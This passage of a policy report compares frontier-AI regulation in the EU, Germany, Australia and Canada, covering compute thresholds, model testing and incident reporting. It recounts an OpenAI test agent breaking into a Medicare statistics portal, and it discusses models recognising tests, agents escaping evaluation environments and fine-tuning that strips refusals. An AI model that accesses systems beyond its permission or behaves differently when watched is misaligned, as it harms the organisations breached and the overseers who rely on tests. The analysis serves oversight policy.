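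The government's reasoning is also inconsistent. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* page argues that companies' voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms. Ministers accept that argument for chatbots but not for frontier model developers, even though those developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems that same summer.

### What a Canadian regulator could do about a frontier model

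The critics mainly object that no Canadian regulator has the power to inspect a frontier model, order its developer to fix it or keep it off the market because it is dangerous. The two bills would not change this. If a developer announced that its newest model could disable a hospital's computers, the government could ask for a meeting, as it did after Tumbler Ridge. The police could investigate an actual attack under the criminal law, but this does not replace a duty to prevent one.

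Safety advocates have nevertheless given Bill C-34 a cautious welcome. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step if the government gets the bill and its regulations right, according to Global News. He and another advocate said that protecting Canadians from chatbots would take more work. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) is more critical of Bill C-36. It argues that the bill fails to deal meaningfully with well-documented harms from AI and that many of the privacy rights it presents as new restate existing law. The CCLA is concerned with how ordinary uses of AI harm people's rights, so even a strict law on frontier models would not satisfy it.

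Canada benefits from European rules at no cost to its taxpayers, because a developer that tests and secures a model for the EU will usually sell the same model in Canada, with many of the same protections. But Canada has no right to see the Model Report that the developer sends to the AI Office, and the AI Office has no reason to consider risks specific to Canada. If a developer withheld a model from Europe to avoid the rules, Canadians could still be using it, and their government would not know what tests the developer had skipped.

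A narrower frontier law could avoid some of AIDA's problems. It could apply only to the few most capable models, so most Canadian firms would have no new duties, and it could accept documents that developers already prepare for the EU. The planned Commission would have inspectors and the power to issue binding orders and fines, which parliament could extend to frontier developers. The Commission would have to hire people who can judge whether a model is safe, which takes very different skills from handling complaints about intimate images or personal data.

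## Which models and companies are covered

The EU identifies the most capable models by a numerical threshold based on training compute, while Australia and Canada have so far used descriptive terms.

### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Few developers could classify a model from that description alone, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from a written prompt. The compute threshold is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

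The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can do many different things well.

The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission reads this definition as a standard that rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

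Developers have to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, because they book the computers in advance. If they expect to exceed the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and how they calculated it. In the same notification they can argue that the model is an exception, for example because its actual or forecast test results are well below those of the leading models. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers that a model with good filters still poses the risks the filters are meant to reduce.

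The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists the criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute, according to *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

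In the EU, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models is by law a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, even without a designation. But the duty to notify depends mainly on the compute figure, so the developer would have to decide for itself that its model qualifies. A company that can build a powerful model with less compute has little reason to volunteer for more supervision, and the AI Office may have to discover the model on its own.

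### Adjectives in Australia and Canada

The Australian announcement of November 2026 refers to the "most sophisticated models at the cutting edge" but sets no threshold for which models qualify. An Australian Government security advisory for government agencies refers to "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available", which is no more precise.

Rules for "cutting-edge" models could cover 86 models a year or only a handful, depending on how the term is defined. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* reports that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024 and the rest of the world released 13, but that every model at the "true frontier" came from the United States.

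Australia plans to regulate "frontier AI companies", whereas the EU classifies each model separately. A company with a frontier model may also sell small ones, and Australia's announcement does not specify whether the six duties would cover those too. If they did, OpenAI would have duties for a small model that a start-up would not have for an identical one.

Canada's voluntary code of 2023 applies to "advanced generative AI systems" but doesn't set a level of capability. This vagueness does little harm because the code covers only companies that sign it. Those companies make extra promises for public systems, so a powerful model used only inside a laboratory would come with fewer promises than a mediocre public chatbot.

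### Working out the compute

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two figures. One is its number of parameters. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in its training text. The usual approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model forwards and make a prediction, then about four more to work backwards and find out how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so engineers count only the active ones.

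The French company Mistral says its Large 4 model has 49 billion active parameters. If Mistral trained it on 20 trillion tokens, training would have taken 6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under 60% of the threshold.

| Assumed training tokens | Estimated compute | Systemic-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
| 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | About level |
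| 36 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The token counts are assumptions, not figures from Mistral, so this calculation cannot show whether Large 4 is above the threshold. But 36 trillion tokens is realistic, because two of the Commission's example models were trained on that much text, although both have fewer than 2 billion parameters.

The formula also leaves out some of what the EU counts. The official total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data that a model produces for its own or another model's training. If these added 70% to the 20-trillion-token estimate, the model would exceed the threshold. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is just over the threshold.

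Developers can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed used. With the Commission's assumed values for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training at that level at tens of millions of euros, citing the research organisation Epoch AI. Any large technology company could afford this, unlike most universities.

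### The case for counting compute

The main advantage of compute as a criterion is that a developer knows it before the model exists. Hacking ability can be tested only once there is a model, which may already be capable of an attack. A company that books thousands of chips for a month can tell the regulator before training starts, and the regulator can ask what precautions it has taken.

Compute is also easier to check than ability. Testers may disagree about how to measure hacking skill, and a model can do badly on purpose, but a data centre keeps records of its chips. The threshold also gives small companies certainty, because they can't cross it without knowingly spending tens of millions of euros on a training run.

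Training compute also still gives some indication of capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models continue to improve with more computing power in initial training, and that developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies evidently expect further gains from scale. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", but considers it the most suitable one for now.

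### What the number misses

Compute becomes a worse guide to how dangerous a model is as training methods improve. If developers learn to get the same ability from half the compute, a new model can fall below the threshold even though it is as dangerous as an older model above it. Meanwhile, chips become faster and cheaper, so more companies can cross the threshold with models far behind the best. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering much weaker ones. The chairs of the Code's drafting groups worried mainly about covering too many models when they warned that the threshold could soon apply to hundreds.

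Training compute does not capture some of the recent progress. Developers now let models use more computing power while they work on an answer, writing out intermediate steps before giving a result. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, expects attackers' capability to depend increasingly on the computing power and time available to them. A model that is harmless when run with little computing power could be dangerous when run with much more, even though its training compute is unchanged.

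Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a model it does not release, then sell a much smaller model that has many of the same skills and could stay under the threshold.

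The EU's total includes the computing power used for fine-tuning and other later training, and excludes only the computing power used to run the finished model. This weakens the common objection that companies now improve their models mostly after initial training, although Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from these later improvements.

Designation and rebuttal are meant to correct both kinds of error. Rebuttal works reasonably well in theory, since a developer with an unremarkable model has good reason to gather the evidence. Designation requires officials to notice a strong model that its developer has not reported, which is much harder with a small staff.

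*Article 51* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new vote on the whole AI Act. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have published a review of it since the chairs asked for an update.

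### Models that never reach the market

A threshold based on training would be most useful for models that have not yet been released, but it is unclear whether the AI Act covers them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A separate article of the Act excludes the same activities from the whole Act. And a company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market.

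The preamble to the EU AI Act refers to managing risks along a model's entire life cycle. The Commission considers this cycle to begin with the main training run, and it expects developers to assess risks continuously from then on and to notify it before training ends.

These positions are consistent if the developer intends to release the model. A company that plans a European launch in March must start assessing risks before then, or it would be in breach on the first day. If a developer never intends to release a model, the exclusion appears to apply, so the life-cycle duties would not. The guidelines support this reading in places, since they refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". But they are not binding, and the members of the European Parliament who disagree with the Commission about this may have to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to settle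 it.

The Commission narrows the gap by reading two terms broadly. It counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Using a secret model to run European customer service might count, but using it only to research better chips probably would not. It is less clear whether a secret model would be covered if the company used it only to train a smaller model that it sells.

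The other term is "model". The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one main training run as the same model. EU duties would have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into the Medicare portal during training if OpenAI had built it from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe. If it came from a new run, the duties might not have applied until release. The victims would have suffered the same breach either way, and they could hardly have known which case applied.

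Australia's wording would avoid that distinction, because any frontier company operating in the country would have to maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", as quoted by Piper Alderman. As worded, this goes further than the EU rule. But only the security duty mentions development, and the announcement does not specify whether independent evaluation or risk management would also start before release.

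The difference also matters for models that only a few organisations can use. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model, and the United States Studies Centre notes that none in the first wave were Australian. The EU's duties would begin as soon as one European customer received such a model commercially, even free of charge. Under the Australian plan, Anthropic's other business in the country might be enough for duties to apply.

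Australia is also considering a rule that needs no threshold. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the rapid review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct. A company would be guilty if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence could cover an unreleased prototype or a small model that no frontier law would include. However, it would apply only after the harm occurred, and a prosecutor would need to show which steps were reasonable, which is easier if a regulator has already specified them.

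### Open-weight models

A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download its parameters. The AI Act's open-source exemption covers such a model only if its licence is also open. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research or requires a special licence above a certain number of users. A developer can forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety and keep the exemption, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target anyone.

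The Commission reasons that open models already provide much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to produce. This is convincing for a bank that wants to know how a model works, but less so for dangerous abilities, because people can't learn whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems just by downloading it.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the 10^25 threshold matters even more to open-weight developers than to others. Those who cross it must meet the documentation requirements they were exempt from, as well as the safety duties. This is a reason for the Commission not to set the threshold too low, but setting it too high is harder to correct once people have downloaded the model.

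A developer cannot always avoid the rules by keeping its model out of Europe. If another company puts the model into a product sold in the EU, the developer becomes the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU, in which case the duties pass to the company that made the product. A small European firm that ignored such an exclusion could become responsible for the safety of a model it did not train.

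Australia's announcement does not mention open-weight models. Piper Alderman reports that the parliamentary committee recommended government support for Australians who adapt these models, as a way to build domestic capability. The bill would work against that recommendation if it treated everyone who adapts a frontier model as a frontier company.

### Firms that modify another company's model

Most firms that adapt a model change it only slightly. The Leipzig company with the hiring tool, for example, might train its model further on a few thousand job applications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Large 4, at the assumed 20 trillion tokens, that would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Leipzig firm would use a tiny fraction of that.

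Firms often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. A firm that does become a provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too, and the firm takes on the safety duties.

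The one-third rule protects ordinary businesses well, but it is a poor way to find dangerous modifications. It takes very little compute to train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests for attack programs. The rule is only an indication, and the Commission's underlying test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Officials could therefore argue that a modification counts even if it used little compute, but that may not help much if the person who made it is anonymous.

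A rule based on what the modification does would suit these cases better. For example, a firm could become responsible if it knowingly removed protections against cyber attacks, whatever the modification cost. The Leipzig firm would still have no new duties, and it would not need to know how much compute the original developer had used.

### What evidence would settle the threshold

The dispute over the 10^25 FLOP threshold is partly about facts that regulators could collect. They would need the training compute of a few dozen recent models and each model's results on the same tests of dangerous abilities. They should run the tests with several time limits, because a model that does badly with little time may do better with more. If nearly all the models that can carry out serious cyber attacks are above some level of compute, and few others are, that level is a good threshold. If any level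 that excludes most other models also excludes many dangerous ones, no single compute threshold will work.

The AI Office is in the best position to do this because developers already have to report their compute, and signatories of the Code also send test results. Companies that train models below the present threshold do not have to notify the office, so it would have to choose some of those models and test them itself. Otherwise it could not learn what the threshold misses.

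It would also help to know how often developers have challenged their classification and how many succeeded. If the Commission accepts most challenges, the compute threshold is probably too low. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would exclude many unremarkable models. A model with 49 billion active parameters would then need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. But a higher threshold would also miss more small, strong models, so the Commission should check their test results before raising it.

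The comparison would need repeating, perhaps every year, because training methods change. If it showed that compute predicts danger only roughly, legislators could keep a low compute threshold for notification and use tests to decide which developers must meet the expensive duties. Australia could adopt that design from the start because it has not set a compute threshold.

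## Who tests the models, and with what access

Governments can use a threshold to decide which models to worry about, but someone still has to find out what those models can do. Testing arrangements differ in who runs the tests and whether the developer can refuse.

### Four kinds of testing

A developer's own staff can test whether its next model can break into a power station's computers. They know the model best and can start while it is still in training, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

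The developer can also hire an outside firm. Outsiders may notice what its own staff missed, but the developer picks the firm, negotiates how much access the firm gets and can pick another next time.

A public institute can test the model before release if the developer agrees. It does not need the developer's money, and a government may know things about attackers that a private firm does not. If the developer refuses, the institute has to wait until the model is on sale and use it as any customer would.

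If a developer is unwilling to have its model tested, only a regulator with the legal power to demand access and penalise refusal can test it.

| | Developer's own tests | Outside firm | Public institute, by consent | Regulator can compel tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act requires them for models with systemic risk | Code of Practice normally requires them | Possible, through national institutes | Yes |
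| Germany | Same EU rule | Same EU Code | New institute, still very small | Only through the AI Office |
| Australia | Implied by the planned duty to manage risks | Could count as independent evaluation under the planned law | Yes | Planned |
| Canada | Promised by signatories of the 2023 code | Promised by the same companies | Yes | No |

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The Code of Practice, not the AI Act, requires outside testing. A signatory must normally have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators need knowledge of the risk, experience of testing models and good information security.

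The developer must give evaluators enough time, computing power and information. Where necessary, they should also get access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because they can learn little about whether a model could write an attack program if it refuses every request for one. The developer may not store and analyse their questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could then train the model to do well on the same questions next time.

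The Code lets a developer skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified testers, for instance with an open call, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing tests in its Model Report.

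The exception for developers that fail to find a qualified tester is understandable, since very few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer judges who is qualified, and its confidentiality terms could be strict enough to deter every good candidate. The AI Office can question the search, though probably only after the model has gone on sale.

### Institutes that need consent

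The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known public institute of this kind, and Germany's is explicitly modelled on it, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The UK institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It has £66 million a year, priority access to computing power and better salaries than the rest of the civil service, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

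Even so, the institute's access depends on the companies. Google DeepMind let it test Gemini 3 before release. When asked in a parliamentary question in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion may well help the institute get access, but it also means that a company can refuse without the public finding out.

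#### Germany

Germany has had an institute, AISI Deutschland, since the summer of 2026, though so far it is mostly a joint project of two existing authorities. On 8 June, the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set it up, more than two years after Germany endorsed the idea in Seoul. The government announced the start of work in Berlin on 31 August.

The cyber-security office (BSI) handles attacks and misuse, while the Bundesnetzagentur handles unintended errors, such as a medical program that misses a tumour on an X-ray. An agent that breaks out of a test does not clearly fit either category. dpa-AFX noted that the line between the two is not always clear and gave the summer's break-ins as background. The Council's decision seems to be mainly about cyber security, but Pralle and colleagues report proposals to add loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological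 and nuclear risks.

The institute has no regulatory powers, which may limit its access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in some programs, but the German government at first had no access to it, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Digital minister Wildberger wanted the institute to test such models quickly. In late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet tested it, Hesse reported. The BSI had, however, investigated the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face.

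Pralle and colleagues suspect that the institute's structure could make access harder to get. The Bundesnetzagentur can ask the Commission to use its powers against a developer, so a company might fear that whatever it shows the institute will be used against it in an enforcement case. They suggest that the institute give the two authorities only general findings, without confidential information about particular developers.

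This would probably make companies more willing to cooperate, but the regulator could miss important details. If the institute discovered that a model on sale could shut down hospitals, it would be strange to tell the regulator only that the model poses a cyber risk. An exception for immediate danger would be sensible, and developers could know about it in advance.

The institute also has to compete with AI companies for staff. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Pralle and colleagues recommend a state-owned limited company, which could pay more than a federal authority and carry money over to the next year, if the legislature allowed it. On 27 October, the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).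 In November, the Greens proposed turning the institute into a powerful, independent testing body, and the Bundestag referred their motion to committee (Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026)).

Pralle and colleagues argue that Germany needs its own institute even though the AI Office already supervises the models. Their reason is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, while the AI Act's concept of systemic risk concerns the EU market as a whole. The AI Office might never look into a weakness in software that only German authorities use.

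#### Canada

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. The institute funds much of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the National Research Council.

The "AI for All" strategy of June 2026 promises another C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and conduct what Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada calls "transparent evaluations of AI models". The promise does not specify which models the institute will evaluate or whether it will do so before their release. If "transparent" means that the institute will publish its results, Canadians could learn more than the British public does, but a company that dislikes publicity could decline to take part.

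The strategy also renews funding for technical standards, so that testers can certify products against them. Certificates may help a hospital choose between two products, but they do not help the government examine a model whose developer never applied for one.

#### Australia

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI Safety Institute Establishment Plan Overview* (2026), an internal plan released with heavy redactions, placed the institute inside the department and called for a "trusted, technically rigorous capability" to monitor and test AI. Industry minister Tim Ayres expected the institute to be running in early 2026 but would not give journalists a budget, according to a department transcript. The National AI Plan later put the budget at A$29.9 million.

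The institute works with frontier companies under memorandums of understanding, which normally create no legal duty. It has also taken part in joint tests with institutes abroad, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* describes. These tests examined how AI performs in different languages and whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. They are meant to improve measurement methods, not to determine whether a particular new model is safe to release.

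Under Australia's plans of November 2026, a new regulator could penalise companies that did not let the country's institute assess their models, Information Age reported. Testing would therefore no longer be voluntary. Germany's institute, by contrast, is supposed to win developers' trust by keeping its distance from regulators.

The Australian design is better when a company has something to hide. It may be worse for getting help from the developer's engineers, who know the model's weak points but could do only the legal minimum for an institute they distrust. Australia could reduce this problem by setting a higher minimum that includes, for example, documents on failed tests and time with the engineers.

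### Tests that the Commission can compel

In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act already empowers the AI Office to conduct compulsory evaluations of general-purpose models. It can do so to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases it first consults the board of member state representatives.

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, expressly including source code. Its request must give reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that does not provide access. Before making a formal request, the Office may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

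Some of those experts may come from the scientific panel, a group of 60 specialists who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. This gives researchers outside the Commission a formal way to start an investigation. Panel members will often have to rely on what they can learn from the finished model, although the panel can ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

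Regulators with a legal right to access a model also need a safe place to run it. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment, a German trade site relaying a report by heise. After the summer's break-ins, the Commission sent several companies formal requests for information, which can be the first step towards an investigation.

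Just before enforcement began in August, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office to monitor companies, according to an Associated Press report on KIRO 7. Commission investigators can also interview a developer's employees. These interviews may be as useful as testing the model, because an engineer may remember an alarming result that is missing from the Model Report.

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate models, but the Act does not oblige it to test every model with systemic risk, and the Office could hardly do so with its present staff. Its evaluations will probably resemble tax audits, which reach only some taxpayers but give the others a reason to be careful. This works only if companies believe that an evaluation is reasonably likely.

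### Testing and licensing

None of the four signatories requires government approval before a developer releases a frontier model. In the EU, a developer can start selling a model while the AI Office is still reading its Model Report. Germany has not added an approval requirement of its own. Australia's six planned duties do not include a licence, and its parliamentary committee recommends licences only for large data centres. Canada does not require any model testing.

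A mandatory test produces information about a model, but a company can still release the model after an alarming result unless another rule prevents it. In the EU, the Code requires the company to judge the risk acceptable before release, and the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But officials have to act to stop a release, whereas under a licensing system the release would be unlawful until an authority agreed to it.

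The September Call asks for mandatory testing but not licences. EU law requires developers to do such testing but leaves routine outside evaluation to the Code. Australia plans to require outside evaluation by law, though perhaps only after a model's release.

The United States, which did not sign, has at times come closer to licensing in practice. OpenAI released one new model only to users the authorities had cleared, all of them initially in the United States, according to stol.it's *US-Regierung lässt Zugang zu neuer KI von OpenAI beschränken*. The government also made Anthropic withdraw its most powerful model a few days after release. OpenAI said that such controls should not become the norm. The episode is uncomfortable for the four signatories because a decision in Washington determined when their own companies and authorities could use the model.

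The best argument for a licence applies to models that anyone can download, because no authority can recall them after release. But a licensing authority needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one for cyber attacks, let alone for loss of control. A slow authority would also delay models that are safer than the ones already on sale. A licence that applied only at release would not have prevented the summer's break-ins.

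Legislators could start with a narrower rule that requires approval only for publicly releasing the parameters of a model that has crossed a defined danger level, and leaves other releases to testing and later enforcement. Even this rule would need tests good enough to justify a refusal in court.

### What outside testing finds and misses

In 2025, testing led several companies to add safeguards against the misuse of biology. Bengio and colleagues do not specify how much of that testing outsiders did, so this is stronger evidence for testing before release than for outside testing. The main advantage of outside testing is that someone other than the seller can confirm or dispute the result.

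Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended system, the model has that ability, whatever its developer claims. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester needed more time, better tools or a version with fewer safeguards.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025 and wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools. It expected that more effort would reveal higher performance. The Code's guideline of 20 business days is better than a few days, but criminals can keep trying to misuse a model for as long as it is available.

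Rare failures are even harder to find. Suppose an agent exceeds its permitted limits once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095). For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to run about 30,000 tasks. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would exceed its limits about 100 times daily. Outside testing before release therefore cannot replace monitoring afterwards, particularly for loss of control.

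This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well for that reason, repeating the test does not help. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of real use. Both methods require access that an ordinary customer does not have, so a public institute that receives only the finished product has little chance of noticing the problem.

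### Realistic tests can escape

Evaluators often lower a model's safeguards and give it tools and an open internet connection, because stricter conditions may hide some of its abilities. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* points out that these conditions can also let a test affect the real world, as happened in the summer of 2026.

A sealed environment reduces this danger but can make the result less reliable. If the power station in the test is an obvious imitation and no website loads, a model may recognise the test, or fail at an attack that would have worked on the real internet. The Commission's test environments will have to deal with both problems. A convincing copy of part of the internet would help, as would staff who watch the agents live and can cut the connection. These measures cost far more than sending a list of questions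 to a chatbot, so small institutes may do better to share a facility than to build their own.

More public testing also creates more places from which an agent can escape. The AI Act requires developers to protect their models, and Australia's planned security controls are for frontier companies. Neither is aimed at a government laboratory that runs another developer's model without its safeguards. Australia could use its bill to close this gap by holding its institute to the same containment rules as the companies whose models it tests.

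## What must be reported after an incident, and how fast

Some failures appear only after release or, as in the summer of 2026, during testing, so governments depend on developers to report them. An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health portal is a hard case for the reporting rules because it did little damage and involved a model that was not on sale.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 the agent was researching public spending on medicines for one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for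 Medicare.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. It also retrieved aggregate health statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access. Prime Minister Albanese saw no sign of a broader compromise, and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

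OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past activity, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the breach. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have removed most of the 30-day delay, but only better monitoring of the agents could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

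Further delays followed in Canberra. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning, and staff did not see the email until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then, but OpenAI evidently had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox.

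Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence to the parliamentary committee on 6 October with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical people. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

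Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims even if it has only some of the facts. It also monitors models in training in real time, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. The week before the hearing, the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, and OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then, but it suggests that a deadline of a few days is practical for a company that monitors its agents.

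Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would notify the Australian authorities of such an event within days. It had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government system.

### What the Rapid Review recommends

The prime minister's department led the multi-agency Rapid Review of the breach. The government accepted and published all 18 recommendations but has not released the full report. Information Age reported that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

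According to Piper Alderman, the review recommends considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that agents cause. It also recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents, vulnerabilities and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. The agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare is an example of a near miss. Marles called the agent's contact with the institute "entirely normal" in September, and the failed attempt became known only through the documents tabled in November.

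"Considering" and "exploring" commit the Australian government to little, but in its own announcement it promises a duty to notify. How quickly companies would have to report is still undecided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says they would have to do so immediately, but the ministers said "rapidly", which could mean two days or two weeks.

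The planned protections also need careful limits. The select committee's October letter dealt with information that companies volunteer, while its final report extends the protection to information they must give, as Piper Alderman describes. A company should not need a reward for obeying the law, but some protection may be justified if the authorities would otherwise miss a breach altogether. HeadTopics expects the protection to apply to timely reports. A company that waited 30 days would then lose it, which gives companies some reason to meet the deadline even before any fine.

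As a result of the review, the Department of Home Affairs has also ordered a stocktake of the government's own systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The Medicare portal was an old system, so the stocktake may prevent more breaches of this kind than a reporting rule would.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

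- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report a serious incident and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice, rather than the article, specifies the number of days.

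| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber-security breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
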